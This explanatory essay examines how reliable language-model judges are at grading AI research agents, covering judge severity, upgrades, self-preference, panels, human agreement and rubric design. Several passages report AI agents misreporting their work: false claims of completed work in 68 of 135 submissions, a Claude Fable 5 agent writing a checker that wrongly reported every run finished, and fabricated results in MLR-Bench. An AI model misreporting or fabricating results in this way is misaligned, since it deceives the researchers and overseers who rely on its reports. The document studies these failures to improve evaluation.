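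Judges also compressed the scale on some tasks. On the Portuguese essays, they scored the weakest fifth an average of 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Some of this is regression to the mean, because an essay can land in the top fifth when its human grader was generous, and any other grader would then tend to score it lower. Sunkavalli checked for this with the English essays by sorting them by one human's score and comparing the judges with the other human. All 11 judges still compressed the scale on two of the four essay sets, but the effect was absent on a third and reversed on the fourth. The spread of a judge's scores evidently depends on the task as well as the judge.

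These figures probably overstate the severity differences that a detailed research rubric would produce. Judges have more room to differ in strictness when giving a mark out of 1,000 than when deciding whether one requirement is met, and Sunkavalli's judges had to answer within 100 tokens, which ruled out reasoning before the score. The study is also a single-author preprint, and its human reference scores for the Portuguese essays come from practice websites with no record of who graded each essay.

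*SWE Atlas*, Scale AI's benchmark for coding agents, measures both how consistently one judge grades narrow yes-or-no items and how well different judges agree on them. When Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers five times, the average kappa between its gradings was 0.983. In a separate test with 1,306 item verdicts, the kappas between different judges were much lower.

| Pair of judges | Cohen's kappa |
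|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.746 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | 0.837 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 0.739 |

If the pass rates were the same in both tests, these kappas would mean that two models disagree about 10 to 15 times as often as one model disagrees with itself. If half of the items passed, for instance, Gemini and Opus 4.6 would disagree on about 13% of items, and two gradings by Opus 4.5 would disagree on less than 1%. The ratio is rough because the tests used different judges and different samples, but an evaluator who reported only the self-agreement kappa of 0.983 would still greatly understate how much the verdicts depend on the judge.

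### A second judge for laboratory agents

*Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) shows how changing the judge affects a ranking of AI agents. Its 37 tasks are built from real condensed-matter measurements. In one, the agent must measure how a device's voltage depends on current at several temperatures and work out when it becomes superconducting. The agents operate simulated instruments that mostly replay recorded data. Ten combinations of model and agent software attempted each task five times, for a total of 1,850 runs.

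Grading has two stages. GPT-5.2 first reads the agent's code and a timeline of its actions and writes a technical review. It then reads the review with the rest of the agent's work and gives a mark from 0 to 4 against the task's rubric. For the audit, Cai and colleagues selected 207 runs covering every agent, task type and score level, and had GPT-5.4 redo the second stage.

GPT-5.4 gave the same mark as GPT-5.2 to 163 of the runs (79%). It gave a higher mark to 38 and a lower one to 6, so it was 0.16 points more lenient on average, or about 4 points on a 100-point scale. Each judge marked each run once, so some of the changes are ordinary repeat-grading noise. But noise alone would have lowered marks about as often as it raised them.

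The two best and two worst agents kept their places when GPT-5.4 was the judge, and no agent in the middle moved by more than one place. Cai and colleagues conclude that the extremes of the ranking are stable and the order in the middle is uncertain. The agents in third to seventh place averaged between 1.84 and 1.97, a range smaller than the difference in severity between the judges.

That comparison would be harmless if GPT-5.4 were equally lenient to every agent, but the audit is too small to establish this. It covered about 21 runs per agent, and the counts of changed marks imply a standard error of roughly 0.1 points for GPT-5.4's leniency towards any one agent. Differences in leniency large enough to reorder the whole middle group could therefore go unnoticed. The choice of tasks adds uncertainty too, since the 95% confidence interval for the third-placed agent, from 1.74 to 2.21, includes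 the average marks of all the others in that group.

The audit also cannot detect errors in the first stage, because both judges read the same technical review. If the review wrongly stated that an agent had measured the full range of temperatures, both judges would probably give credit, and the audit would count their shared mistake as agreement. Cai and colleagues acknowledge this and leave regrading both stages to future work. Evaluators who swap judges in other benchmarks should check which steps stay the same. In PaperBench, for instance, a new judge model would change the ranking of the files as well as the verdicts.

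### Judge upgrades

GPT-5.4 is a successor to GPT-5.2, so the laboratory audit also measures how upgrading the judge changes the scores of existing submissions. Sunkavalli's study contains five such comparisons, and in all five the scores shifted by more than chance would explain.

| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
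| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The largest shift is 13% of the scale. The shifts have no consistent direction, even within one family. Sonnet became more lenient with one upgrade and much stricter with the next. Agreement with the human scores also changed in four of the five cases, so an evaluator cannot assume that a newer judge from the same company will behave like its predecessor.

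Upgrading a judge is most damaging when a leaderboard mixes scores from two versions, because a difference in severity between judges then looks like a difference between agents. Suppose the original judge in the invented example gave agent B 50 points, and an upgraded judge that is 13 points stricter later graded agent A. The leaderboard would show 47 for A instead of 60 and wrongly put B first. *SWE Atlas* recommends that developers keep the judge's version fixed when they discuss scores and compare agents only under the same judge.

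Evaluators cannot always keep the same judge version. Some model names refer to whatever version the provider currently serves, so the judge can change without any change in the evaluator's code. Providers also withdraw models. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider ended access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had graded the Portuguese essays but before it could grade the English ones. Evaluators can prepare for these changes by saving all submissions so that a new judge can regrade them, or by regrading a small fixed set whenever the judge may have changed.

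A change of judge may account for a small part of the rise in PaperBench scores since 2025, but outsiders cannot tell how much until Qwen names its judge. An evaluator who knew both judges could measure the effect by having them score the same saved submissions. Accuracy on JudgeEval, PaperBench's own test for judges, would not be enough to measure it, because a judge can agree better with human graders on average and still shift some agents' scores more than others.

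### Judges that grade their own model family

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour work by the same model or by others in its family. It is a judge-by-agent interaction, so it can change a ranking. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for it on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions such as length limits, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. They used rubrics that a program can check, so the judges' mistakes could be identified objectively. Some judges were more than 50% more likely to pass an unmet requirement when the answer was their own.

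Self-preference raises an agent's score more when the agent fails more requirements. If a judge wrongly passes 10% of the items other agents fail and 15% of the items it fails itself, self-preference adds three points to its own score when it meets 40% of the items and half a point when it meets 90%. Vaguer rubrics can produce larger effects. On HealthBench, where criteria often call for judgment, Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference skewed models' scores by up to 10 points.

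This matters for *Into the Unknown*, in which GPT-6 Astra is both the judge and the top-ranked agent. Astra judged every result in the main comparison, and Lee and colleagues did not re-score all the agents with another judge. They also tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a judge, but they measured its consistency, not how it ranked the agents.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Direction-specific items passed | Submissions that pass integrity, out of 15 |
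|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 |

OpenAI's models produced 17 of the 21 submissions that passed the integrity rubric, and an OpenAI model graded them all. OpenAI's agents may simply have been more careful, but a skew as large as the largest on HealthBench could reverse Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 on either rubric (7.4 points on one, 3.6 on the other). The strict integrity gate also magnifies any leniency by the judge. Self-preference is unlikely to explain Astra's lead of more than 30 points over the three open-weight agents on the direction-specific rubrics.

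Nobody has shown whether Astra is too generous to its own papers. A comparison with the scientists' own judgments cannot settle this either, because Lee and colleagues asked the scientists to assess papers by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but none by Astra.

A judge might favour its own work because it recognises the style, or because it misses the same things when grading as when writing. Claude Fable 5's work on one of the problems is a possible example of the second cause. The model left four planned experiments out of its schedule, then wrote a completion checker based on the same schedule, which reported that all 41 runs were finished. A judge built on the same model might accept that report for the same reason the agent did. Hiding the agent's name, as Cai and colleagues did in the laboratory benchmark, may reduce bias from recognition, but it cannot help a judge notice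 errors that it and the agent both tend to miss.

One apparent remedy, having each agent graded only by another company's judge, lets differences in the judges' severity affect the ranking. Suppose companies X and Y each make an agent and a judge, and all four pairings produce scores.

| | X's agent | Y's agent |
|---|---|---|
| X's judge | 84 | 80 |
| Y's judge | 76 | 78 |

If each agent received only the rival judge's score, Y's agent would win by 80 to 76, largely because Y's judge is stricter. With all four scores, the evaluator can instead compare the gap between the agents under each judge. X's agent leads by four points under X's judge and trails by two under Y's. This comparison cancels out differences in strictness, so the six-point difference between the gaps is the two judges' combined self-preference, provided that nothing else about the agents affects the judges differently.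 X's agent is one point better if both judges are equally biased, but two points worse if only X's judge is biased. The evaluator cannot tell from the four scores which case is true, and so also needs a judge from a company that made neither agent.

### Panels of several judges

A panel averages the scores of several judge models or has them vote. The case for a panel is that different models make different mistakes, which partly cancel. According to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Verga and colleagues (2024) found that juries of smaller judges from different vendors can reduce bias.

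Sunkavalli's variance figures suggest that a panel of judges could reduce error much more than repeated grading by one judge. If an evaluator picks one judge at random from a pool like the 12 in that study and grades an essay once, the score will typically differ from the pool's average by about 98 points out of 1,000. Averaging four grades from the same judge reduces this difference only to about 91 points, but averaging one grade from each of four judges reduces it to about 49. The four passes that Lee and colleagues got from Astra would probably have reduced the error more if they had come from several models.

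The objection to using a panel of judges is that they make many of the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites two studies on this. Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the larger and more accurate ones make highly correlated errors, even across providers. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as capability increases. A panel of the best available judges may therefore be the least diverse.

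If each judge's error has a standard deviation σ, and any two judges' errors have a correlation ρ, the error of the average of *J* judges has a standard deviation of

σ√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*J*).

The table applies this to judges whose individual errors have a standard deviation of 8 points out of 100.

| Number of judges | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
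| 3 | 4.6 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 7.3 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 5.7 | 7.2 |

When judges' errors have a correlation of 0.8, using three judges costs three times as much as using one and reduces the error by less than a tenth. Most of the possible gain comes from the first few judges, so a large panel is rarely worth the price.

Averaging across judges can leave errors in place. In the essay study, 11 of the 12 judges were stricter than the human reference on the Portuguese essays, and a panel of all 12 would still have scored them 88 points too low on average. Pombal and colleagues similarly found that combining several judges reduced self-preference without eliminating it.

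The choice of judges for a panel can favour some agents. Suppose a panel averages the scores of one judge each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each judge gives its own company's agent six extra points. Each of those companies' agents then gains two points on average, which leaves the ranking among them fair but puts an open-weight agent from a developer with no judge on the panel at a two-point disadvantage. When a comparison includes agents from developers without a judge, the evaluator can check whether the result holds when each judge in turn is left out. This requires no new grading if the evaluator has kept each judge's verdicts.

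## Agreement between model judges and human graders

Several model judges can agree on the same wrong verdict, so checking a replication judge also requires human labels, which are people's verdicts on the same rubric items. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a language model rewrote rubrics to make them clearer without seeing any human verdicts. Five judge models then agreed more with one another, but no more with humans.

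### JudgeEval

JudgeEval, Starace and colleagues' test for model judges, contains partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from a small development set. Some replications were written from scratch, and others started from the paper's released code. The team graded each replication by hand against the paper's rubric and treated those grades as ground truth.

Every candidate judge used SimpleJudge's prompts and file selection, so only the underlying model changed. The figures below are averages over the papers, with each paper weighted equally regardless of how many leaves its rubric has. The random judge marks each leaf as met or unmet by chance.

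| Judge model | Cost per paper | F1 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | $0 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $8 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini | $66 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | $72 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | $120 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| o1 | $830 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

GPT-4o-mini was only a little better than guessing. The most accurate judge, o1, cost more than two thirds of the $1,200 per submission that the team assumed for a human expert. Grading one agent's 60 submissions with o1 would have cost about $50,000. The team chose o3-mini, which scored almost the same as o1 and cost less than a tenth as much.

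The random judge's precision of 0.49 suggests that the human graders marked about half of the leaves as met. Two graders would then agree about half the time by chance, so o3-mini's accuracy of 83% (F1 of 0.83) corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66. If the human labels were right, roughly one in six of its verdicts was wrong.

### Why code is harder to grade than results

The judges' F1 varied a great deal with the type of rubric item.

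| Judge model | Code Development | Execution | Result Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| o1-mini | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| o1 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

For one Result Match item in PaperBench, the judge must decide whether the recorded scores show that removing a certain term from a forecasting method makes it worse in every setting. This requires finding a table among the output files and comparing its numbers. Even GPT-4o-mini did this fairly well, although it performed close to chance on Execution items.

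A Code Development item from the same paper requires code that generates a model's predictions on a test set, grades them by exact match and builds two datasets from the outcome. The judge has to find the relevant functions, follow them across files and work out what they would do without running the code. Correct implementations can vary widely, and a wrong one may differ from a right one by a single default setting. The judge must also decide whether a departure from the paper matters. When SimpleJudge has to leave files out of a long submission, a correct implementation in one of them appears to be missing.

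Execution items probably fall in between because the log often shows whether a step ran, but the judge must still check that the step did what the item requires. Execution and Result Match items may also be easier to grade because they fail automatically when the reproduction script is missing.

This matters because the agents of early 2025 earned nearly all their credit on Code Development items. With the step-by-step set-up, o1 scored 43.3% on those items, 4.5% on Execution and 0% on Result Match. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the main set-up, scored 35.4%, 1.8% and 0.7%. PaperBench's original ranking therefore rested mostly on the items its judge graded least accurately. PaperBench Code-Dev contains only Code Development items, so the relevant F1 for that variant is 0.72 instead of 0.83. If the scores around 90 that Qwen published in 2026 are for the full benchmark, the agents must now be earning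 substantial credit on the other item types, where the judge was more accurate.

### Gaps in JudgeEval's design

With only five papers, each contributes a fifth of the average, so one unusually clear rubric could raise the F1 noticeably. The difference of 0.01 between o1 and o3-mini is too small to mean anything on this sample, and Starace and colleagues suggest that even o1's slightly larger leads on Code Development and Execution may be noise. They also chose o3-mini using the same data on which they report its accuracy, which probably inflates the figure slightly.

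PaperBench gives no figure for how often two human graders agreed with each other, and its cost comparison assumes that an expert grades perfectly. But experts make mistakes when they grade hundreds of items, and JudgeEval, the paper's benchmark for model judges, counts it as the judge's error when the judge disagrees with a mistaken human grade. Some items may also have no single right answer, because two competent people can read the requirement differently.

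Replications made from the authors' code may differ from the submissions that the judge grades in practice. Starace and colleagues found that the released code was often incomplete or buggy, so these replications were not perfect. But the code was written by people who understood the method, and it probably uses the paper's own terms, which makes an implementation easy to find. An agent may spread the same work across oddly named files.

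Agents also claim more than they have done. Lee and colleagues found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 of the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown*, and false claims of completed work in 68. Researchers who release code have little reason to fool a grader, so JudgeEval probably contains few such claims. Starace and colleagues themselves call for tests with submissions deliberately built to mislead the judge.

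### A newer judge on research plans

JudgeEval's five models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models are probably more accurate. Some evidence comes from *Idea2Plan* (2025), a benchmark in which language models write research plans and a judge answers yes-or-no rubric questions about them. To test judges, *Idea2Plan* sampled one plan for each of 30 papers. Two annotators independently answered every question and agreed on 88.4% of them (kappa 0.768), and a third settled the disagreements.

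GPT-5 reached an F1 of 0.937 against the settled labels, the highest of the judges tested. Every judge passed unmet items more often than it failed met ones. The benchmark's main evaluation nevertheless used a cheaper model, o4-mini.

GPT-5, with an F1 of 0.937, was roughly as close to the settled labels as a single annotator was, even though the annotators' own answers had helped to create those labels. The two annotators gave different answers to 11.6% of the questions. Each question has only two possible answers, so the third annotator always sided with one of them, and on average each of the two matched the settled label on 94.2% of questions. The comparison is approximate because it sets an F1 against a share of matching answers, but the two measures are usually close when about half of the items pass, and the reported kappa implies that about half did.

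The result does not carry over directly to replications. A plan is one text, and the judge mainly checks whether it proposes something, whereas grading a replication requires deciding whether code spread over many files does what the agent claims. If a judge's accuracy varies as much with the type of question as it did in JudgeEval, grading a plan should be among the easier tasks.

### Scientists' verdicts on agents' own research

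In *Into the Unknown*, Lee and colleagues tested whether their rubrics and judge could replace a scientist's reading by asking the original papers' authors to assess follow-ups that agents had written. Each author received three, by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in random order and without the agents' names.

The authors answered three questions about each follow-up: whether it met the goal of the research direction, what major weaknesses a reviewer would raise, and whether it came anywhere near the original paper in quality or impact. Lee and colleagues split the answers by hand into single criticisms. They checked whether a rubric item addressed each criticism, which they call coverage, and if one did, whether the judge's verdict agreed with the scientist's.

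| | Meeting the direction | Major weaknesses | Quality and impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticisms by scientists | 41 | 133 | 73 |
| Covered by the rubrics, all criticisms pooled | 100% | 94.0% | 75.3% |
| Judge agrees, of those covered, pooled | 100% | 83.2% | 63.6% |
| Judge agrees, of those covered, averaged over papers | 100% | 80.3% | 68.7% |

The agreement figures leave out criticisms that no rubric item addressed. When these are included, the rubrics and judge together reproduced 104 of the 133 criticisms about weaknesses (78%) and 35 of the 73 about quality and impact (48%). The uncertainty is also large, with a 95% interval of 50% to 80% for pooled agreement on quality and impact.

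The perfect agreement on meeting the direction is weaker evidence than it looks. The scientists had set the conditions for success themselves, so the rubric already contained much of what they would look for. No submission in the benchmark met every condition, so agreement on all 41 judgments probably means that the scientists answered no every time. In that case, a judge that failed every paper without reading it would have agreed with them just as often. The result does show that the scientists found no success that the rubric had missed. Such a miss would have been a serious problem for the benchmark.

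The study also starts from the scientists' criticisms, so it can reveal faults that the judge missed but not faults that the judge reported wrongly. A judge that flagged everything as a fault would do well. This limitation matters most for the integrity rubric, which 114 of the 135 submissions failed. None of the three questions asked the scientists about integrity, and nobody has reported how many of those 114 failures an expert would confirm.

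In one disagreement with the judge, a materials scientist objected that a follow-up paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work motivated the new method. Two rubric items covered this: whether the published literature supports the method's motivation, and how seriously the paper engages with that literature. The judge rated the paper highly on both, citing its comparisons with several named methods. The paper did contain those comparisons, but they did not explain why the new method took the form it did. Lee and colleagues conclude that questions of scientific merit still need expert review. They also suggest turning such criticisms into new rubric items, which would help with recurring faults but could not anticipate new ones.

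In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents attempted the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the attempts. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. Authors who have already answered a question can spot a subtle mistake quickly, but they may also favour their own approach. Unlike the scientists in *Into the Unknown*, these authors did not set their conditions for accepting a result before seeing the attempts. Two cases are too few to estimate a pass rate or an agreement rate, but the rejections are consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding that agents rarely satisfy the scientist who posed the problem.

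### AI reviewers without a rubric

An AI reviewer writes its own list of a paper's faults, as a journal referee does, instead of checking the items in a rubric. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) compared AI and human reviews of 82 papers with published peer reviews from *Nature* and its sister journals. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the manuscripts as first submitted. Over 469 hours, 45 scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms from the human and AI reviews. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, and finally whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

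On a composite of the three ratings, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the highest-rated human reviewer of each paper. The other two models were statistically indistinguishable from that reviewer. The models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human did, but their correct ones were more often significant and well supported. Part of the advantage may come from limiting each model to five criticisms per paper. Human reviews contained 8.8 on average, and including minor criticisms lowers a reviewer's average score.

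The study also found little overlap between reviewers, whether human or AI. A model raised 27.1% of the points that a given human reviewer had raised, and another human raised 25.8%. An AI reviewer that misses most of a scientist's criticisms may therefore be no worse than a second scientist. On a separate measure, pairs of AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0% and pairs of human reviewers by 3.1%, so a panel of models would bring fewer independent views than a panel of people.

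Kim and colleagues identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews. Most incorrect criticisms came from three of them: lacking knowledge of a subfield's conventions, losing track of material across long papers and supplementary files, and exaggerating minor issues. A rubric reduces the risk of exaggeration because the judge does not choose what to criticise. It does not help much with long papers and files, and a judge that lacks knowledge of a field's conventions may still misread a rubric item.

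Some benchmarks use AI reviewers to grade whole papers. In *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), agents propose their own research ideas and write papers, and language models score the papers on qualities such as clarity, novelty and soundness. Chen and colleagues found fabricated or invalidated results in about 80% of the tasks they gave to coding agents, as Lee and colleagues note. A high score from a reviewer that reads only the paper is therefore weak evidence of good research.

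### How often human experts disagree

Human graders disagree with each other, which limits how closely a model judge can agree with them. The NeurIPS machine learning conference measured disagreement between reviewers in 2014 and 2021 by sending about 10% of its submissions to two separate committees. According to Kim and colleagues, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). If the committees accepted a quarter of submissions, that corresponds to a kappa of about 0.33.

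People agree no better on some smaller questions. In *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), two researchers rated the relevance of 280 papers to a review they were writing, and their kappa was 0.31. Kappas between a researcher and a language model were lower, at 0.17 for one pair and almost zero for the other.

Agreement is higher when graders check specific requirements. For *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, two experts and several judge models marked whether answers to 101 tasks met each criterion of an expert-written rubric. The kappa between the two experts was 0.589. The kappa between judge and expert, averaged over the two experts, was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

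| What people judged | Cohen's kappa between people |
|---|---|
| Relevance of a paper to a literature review | 0.31 |
| Acceptance of a conference paper | about 0.33, if a quarter are accepted |
| Criteria for professional answers | 0.589 |
| Rubric questions about research plans | 0.768 |

The studies used different people and material, so the table is only suggestive. It is consistent with the idea behind rubrics, which is that people agree more about narrow questions than about the overall merit of a piece of work.

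A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Suppose every item has a correct answer, and each human grader independently finds it with probability *a*. Two graders agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

*A* = *a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Solving for *a* gives *a* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1))/2, assuming people are right more often than not. If two experts agree on 80% of items, each is right on about 89%. A flawless judge would therefore agree with either expert on about 89% of items and appear wrong on the other 11%.

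When about half of the items are met and two graders' mistakes are independent, the kappa between them is the product of each one's kappa with the correct grades. The *PRBench* experts had a kappa of about 0.59 with each other, so on these assumptions each had a kappa of about 0.77 with the correct grades (0.77 × 0.77 ≈ 0.59). A perfect judge would have scored 0.77 against them, and o4-mini's 0.603 suggests that it was about as accurate as one expert. Judges do worse in some other evaluations, such as *ResearchRubrics* (2025), where their agreement with people was at least 12 points below the best agreement between humans.

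The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much JudgeEval's missing figure could matter. If PaperBench's human graders were right on 94% of leaves, as the annotators in *Idea2Plan* appear to have been, o3-mini's measured accuracy of 83% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 88%. If they were right on 90%, its true accuracy would be about 91%. So between a quarter and a half of the judge's apparent errors could be the graders' errors instead. But if the judge and the graders tend to make the same mistakes, for instance by trusting the same misleading comment in the code, the measured 83% may be too high.

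### How many graders a stable label needs

Taking the majority verdict of several people on each item produces a better label. The next table shows how much better, again assuming that graders make mistakes independently.

| Two graders agree on | One grader is right on | Majority of three is right on | Majority of five is right on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of items | 95% | 99% | over 99% |
| 80% | 89% | 96% | 99% |
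| 70% | 82% | 91% | 95% |
| 60% | 72% | 81% | 87% |

Three graders are enough for clear requirements, but vague ones need more graders than a replication benchmark could afford. A majority vote can also be less accurate than a single grader. If a requirement is so misleading that each grader has only a 40% chance of reading it correctly, a majority of three reaches the right verdict 35% of the time and a majority of five 32%. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) proves more generally that larger panels are not always more reliable. It also proposes describing a judge's quality by its rater equivalence, the number of human raters whose combined verdict does as well as the judge. On *PRBench*, o4-mini had a rater equivalence of about one expert.

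Research on other kinds of labels has led to much larger recommended numbers. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed budget of ratings between more items and more raters per item. They fitted a simulator to five sets of human labels, which covered toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations, offensive language and tweets about jobs. For each simulated item, the raters and model A drew their answers from the same probability distribution, while model B drew from a distorted version of it. They then tested whether a statistical comparison could detect that A was closer to the raters than B was. Budgets ranged from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with between 1 and 500 raters per item.

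For every dataset, a budget of 1,000 ratings or fewer was enough with at least one way of measuring the difference, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than 10 raters per item, compared with the usual three to five. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) suggested that as many as 100 raters per item could make comparisons more sensitive. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that budgets must be larger still when the analysis accounts for each rater's habits, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other.

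The figure of 10 does not automatically apply to rubric grading. People can reasonably disagree about whether a comment is offensive, and a measure that compares the full spread of their answers needs many answers per comment. A rubric item normally calls for one verdict, which the evaluator compares with the judge's. For this kind of accuracy, the simulations favoured many items with few raters each, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached a similar conclusion from real ratings. Studies that rated each document once gave more stable rankings than studies that rated half as many documents twice.

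For replication benchmarks, this suggests spending most of the grading budget on more papers, because items within one submission tend to pass or fail together. A few submissions still need a second grader, because with only one, nobody can tell the judge's errors from the human's. At the cost that Starace and colleagues assumed, regrading one replication of each of JudgeEval's five papers would take about 60 expert hours and $6,000. Where the two graders disagree, a third can settle the item, as in *Idea2Plan*. If the third finds both readings reasonable, the requirement needs rewriting.

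## Wording, answer scale and granularity of rubric items

Two careful graders sometimes disagree because a rubric item has more than one reasonable reading. The rubric's writers can often spot this ambiguity before grading begins.

### Items that invite disagreement

An item may contain several requirements. The PaperBench item on exact-match grading, for example, requires code that generates predictions, grades them and builds two datasets from the results. If an agent does the first two but doesn't build the datasets, a strict judge fails the item and a lenient one passes it. Suppose agents meet each of three such requirements 60% of the time, independently. Then 22% of submissions meet all three, 6% meet none, and the verdict on the other 72% depends on how the judge treats partly finished work.

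An item may also leave its tolerance unstated. "Matches the paper's result" does not specify whether 91.2% is close enough to 93.0%. PaperBench's item on the forecasting method avoids this problem by requiring only that removing a term lowers the score, but it does not specify whether a drop of 0.001, which could easily be chance, is enough.

Later items in PaperBench's rubrics build on earlier ones, but Starace and colleagues acknowledge that the rubrics don't specify which earlier requirements each item needs. They suggest adding explicit dependency graphs. For example, an Execution item might require that the code for evaluating a method has run and recorded its scores. If the code ran but implements the method wrongly, one judge may pass the item because the evaluation ran, and another may fail it because the evaluation didn't test the correct method. On the second reading, the agent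 loses credit on the Code Development, Execution and Result Match items for a single coding mistake.

Finally, the judge may not receive the evidence an item calls for. On Result Match items, SimpleJudge receives neither source code nor images, so it cannot check how the agent computed a number, and it cannot read a result that appears only in a plot. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes a judge that can access the agent's workspace, tools, code history and full record of actions, along with the original paper's figure.

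*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that judges and human raters read absolute top grades such as "Entirely accurate" differently, with the judges sometimes stricter and sometimes more lenient. On one set of long answers, the model Jev seldom gave the top grade for factuality, although the human raters often did. On a set of chatbot answers, all the judges gave the top grade for coherence in five cases where the human label was one level lower. Nobody reworded the grades to see whether the gap closed, so these results don't establish that the wording caused it.

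### A vague item rewritten

Consider an invented replication item:

> The fine-tuned model has been evaluated and its accuracy matches the paper's result.

It combines two requirements, gives no tolerance, and does not identify the test data or where the judge should look. A checkable version would be:

> The fine-tuned model's average accuracy over three seeds on the full test set is between 92.0% and 94.0% in a log or results file that reproduce.sh produced (the paper's value is 93.0%). Ignore how the model was trained, which other items cover.

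The new item covers one number and specifies where the judge can find it. It does not require a particular file name, because agents in PaperBench never see the rubric and so could not know the name. Requiring three seeds (training runs with different random starting points) is fair only if the paper also used three.

The tolerance should reflect how much the result varies by chance. Suppose single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The paper's average and the agent's average each come from three runs, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of

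0.6 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.49 points.

A tolerance of one point would then wrongly fail about 4% of faithful replications, whereas half a point would fail about 31%.

A precisely worded rubric item can still be wrong. One PaperBench item requires the agent to sort a reward into 32 bins by rescaling it to between 0 and 1, multiplying by 32 and rounding down. Because the numbering starts at 0, a reward of exactly 1 lands in a 33rd bin. An agent that sensibly put this reward in the last of the 32 bins would depart from the item's text, and a judge that applied the text literally might fail it.

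Short examples inside a rubric item slightly improve agreement between the judge and humans. *ResearchRubrics*, a benchmark for agents that search the web and write long reports, tested its items with and without a few examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant study. With pass-or-fail grading, the examples raised agreement by 1 to 3 F1 points.

Some faults are hard to express as rubric items. One scientist in *Into the Unknown* complained that a follow-up paper told no story and did not guide the reader through its findings. Lee and colleagues think no item could capture that judgment well.

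### Pass, fail and a grade in between

Designers also choose how many grades an item allows. According to *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), changing the rubric and scale is a cheaper way to reduce noise than adding test items or judges, yet benchmark designers almost never treat the rubric and scale as choices. The paper reports noise floors of 0.41 to 1.24 points for several benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 5. A difference between two systems that is smaller than the noise floor may be only noise. The median improvement that published papers claimed was 0.28 points.

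The clearest evidence on partial credit comes from *ResearchRubrics*, which has 101 tasks and 2,593 criteria, all written by people. Three judge models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) graded reports by three commercial research agents, marking each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, for credit of 1, 0.5 or 0. Nine experts supplied the human verdicts on the 303 reports. The pass-or-fail version counts every "partially satisfied" as a fail. Agreement is measured as macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each grade.

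| Research agent | Score with partial credit | Score with pass or fail | Judge-human F1 with partial credit | Judge-human F1 with pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67.7% | 61.5% | 0.53–0.57 | 0.73–0.76 |
| OpenAI | 66.4% | 59.7% | 0.53–0.56 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Perplexity | 56.6% | 48.7% | 0.53–0.56 | 0.72 |

The middle grade for partial credit lowered agreement by about 19 points on average and did not change the agents' ranking. The team concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell agents apart.

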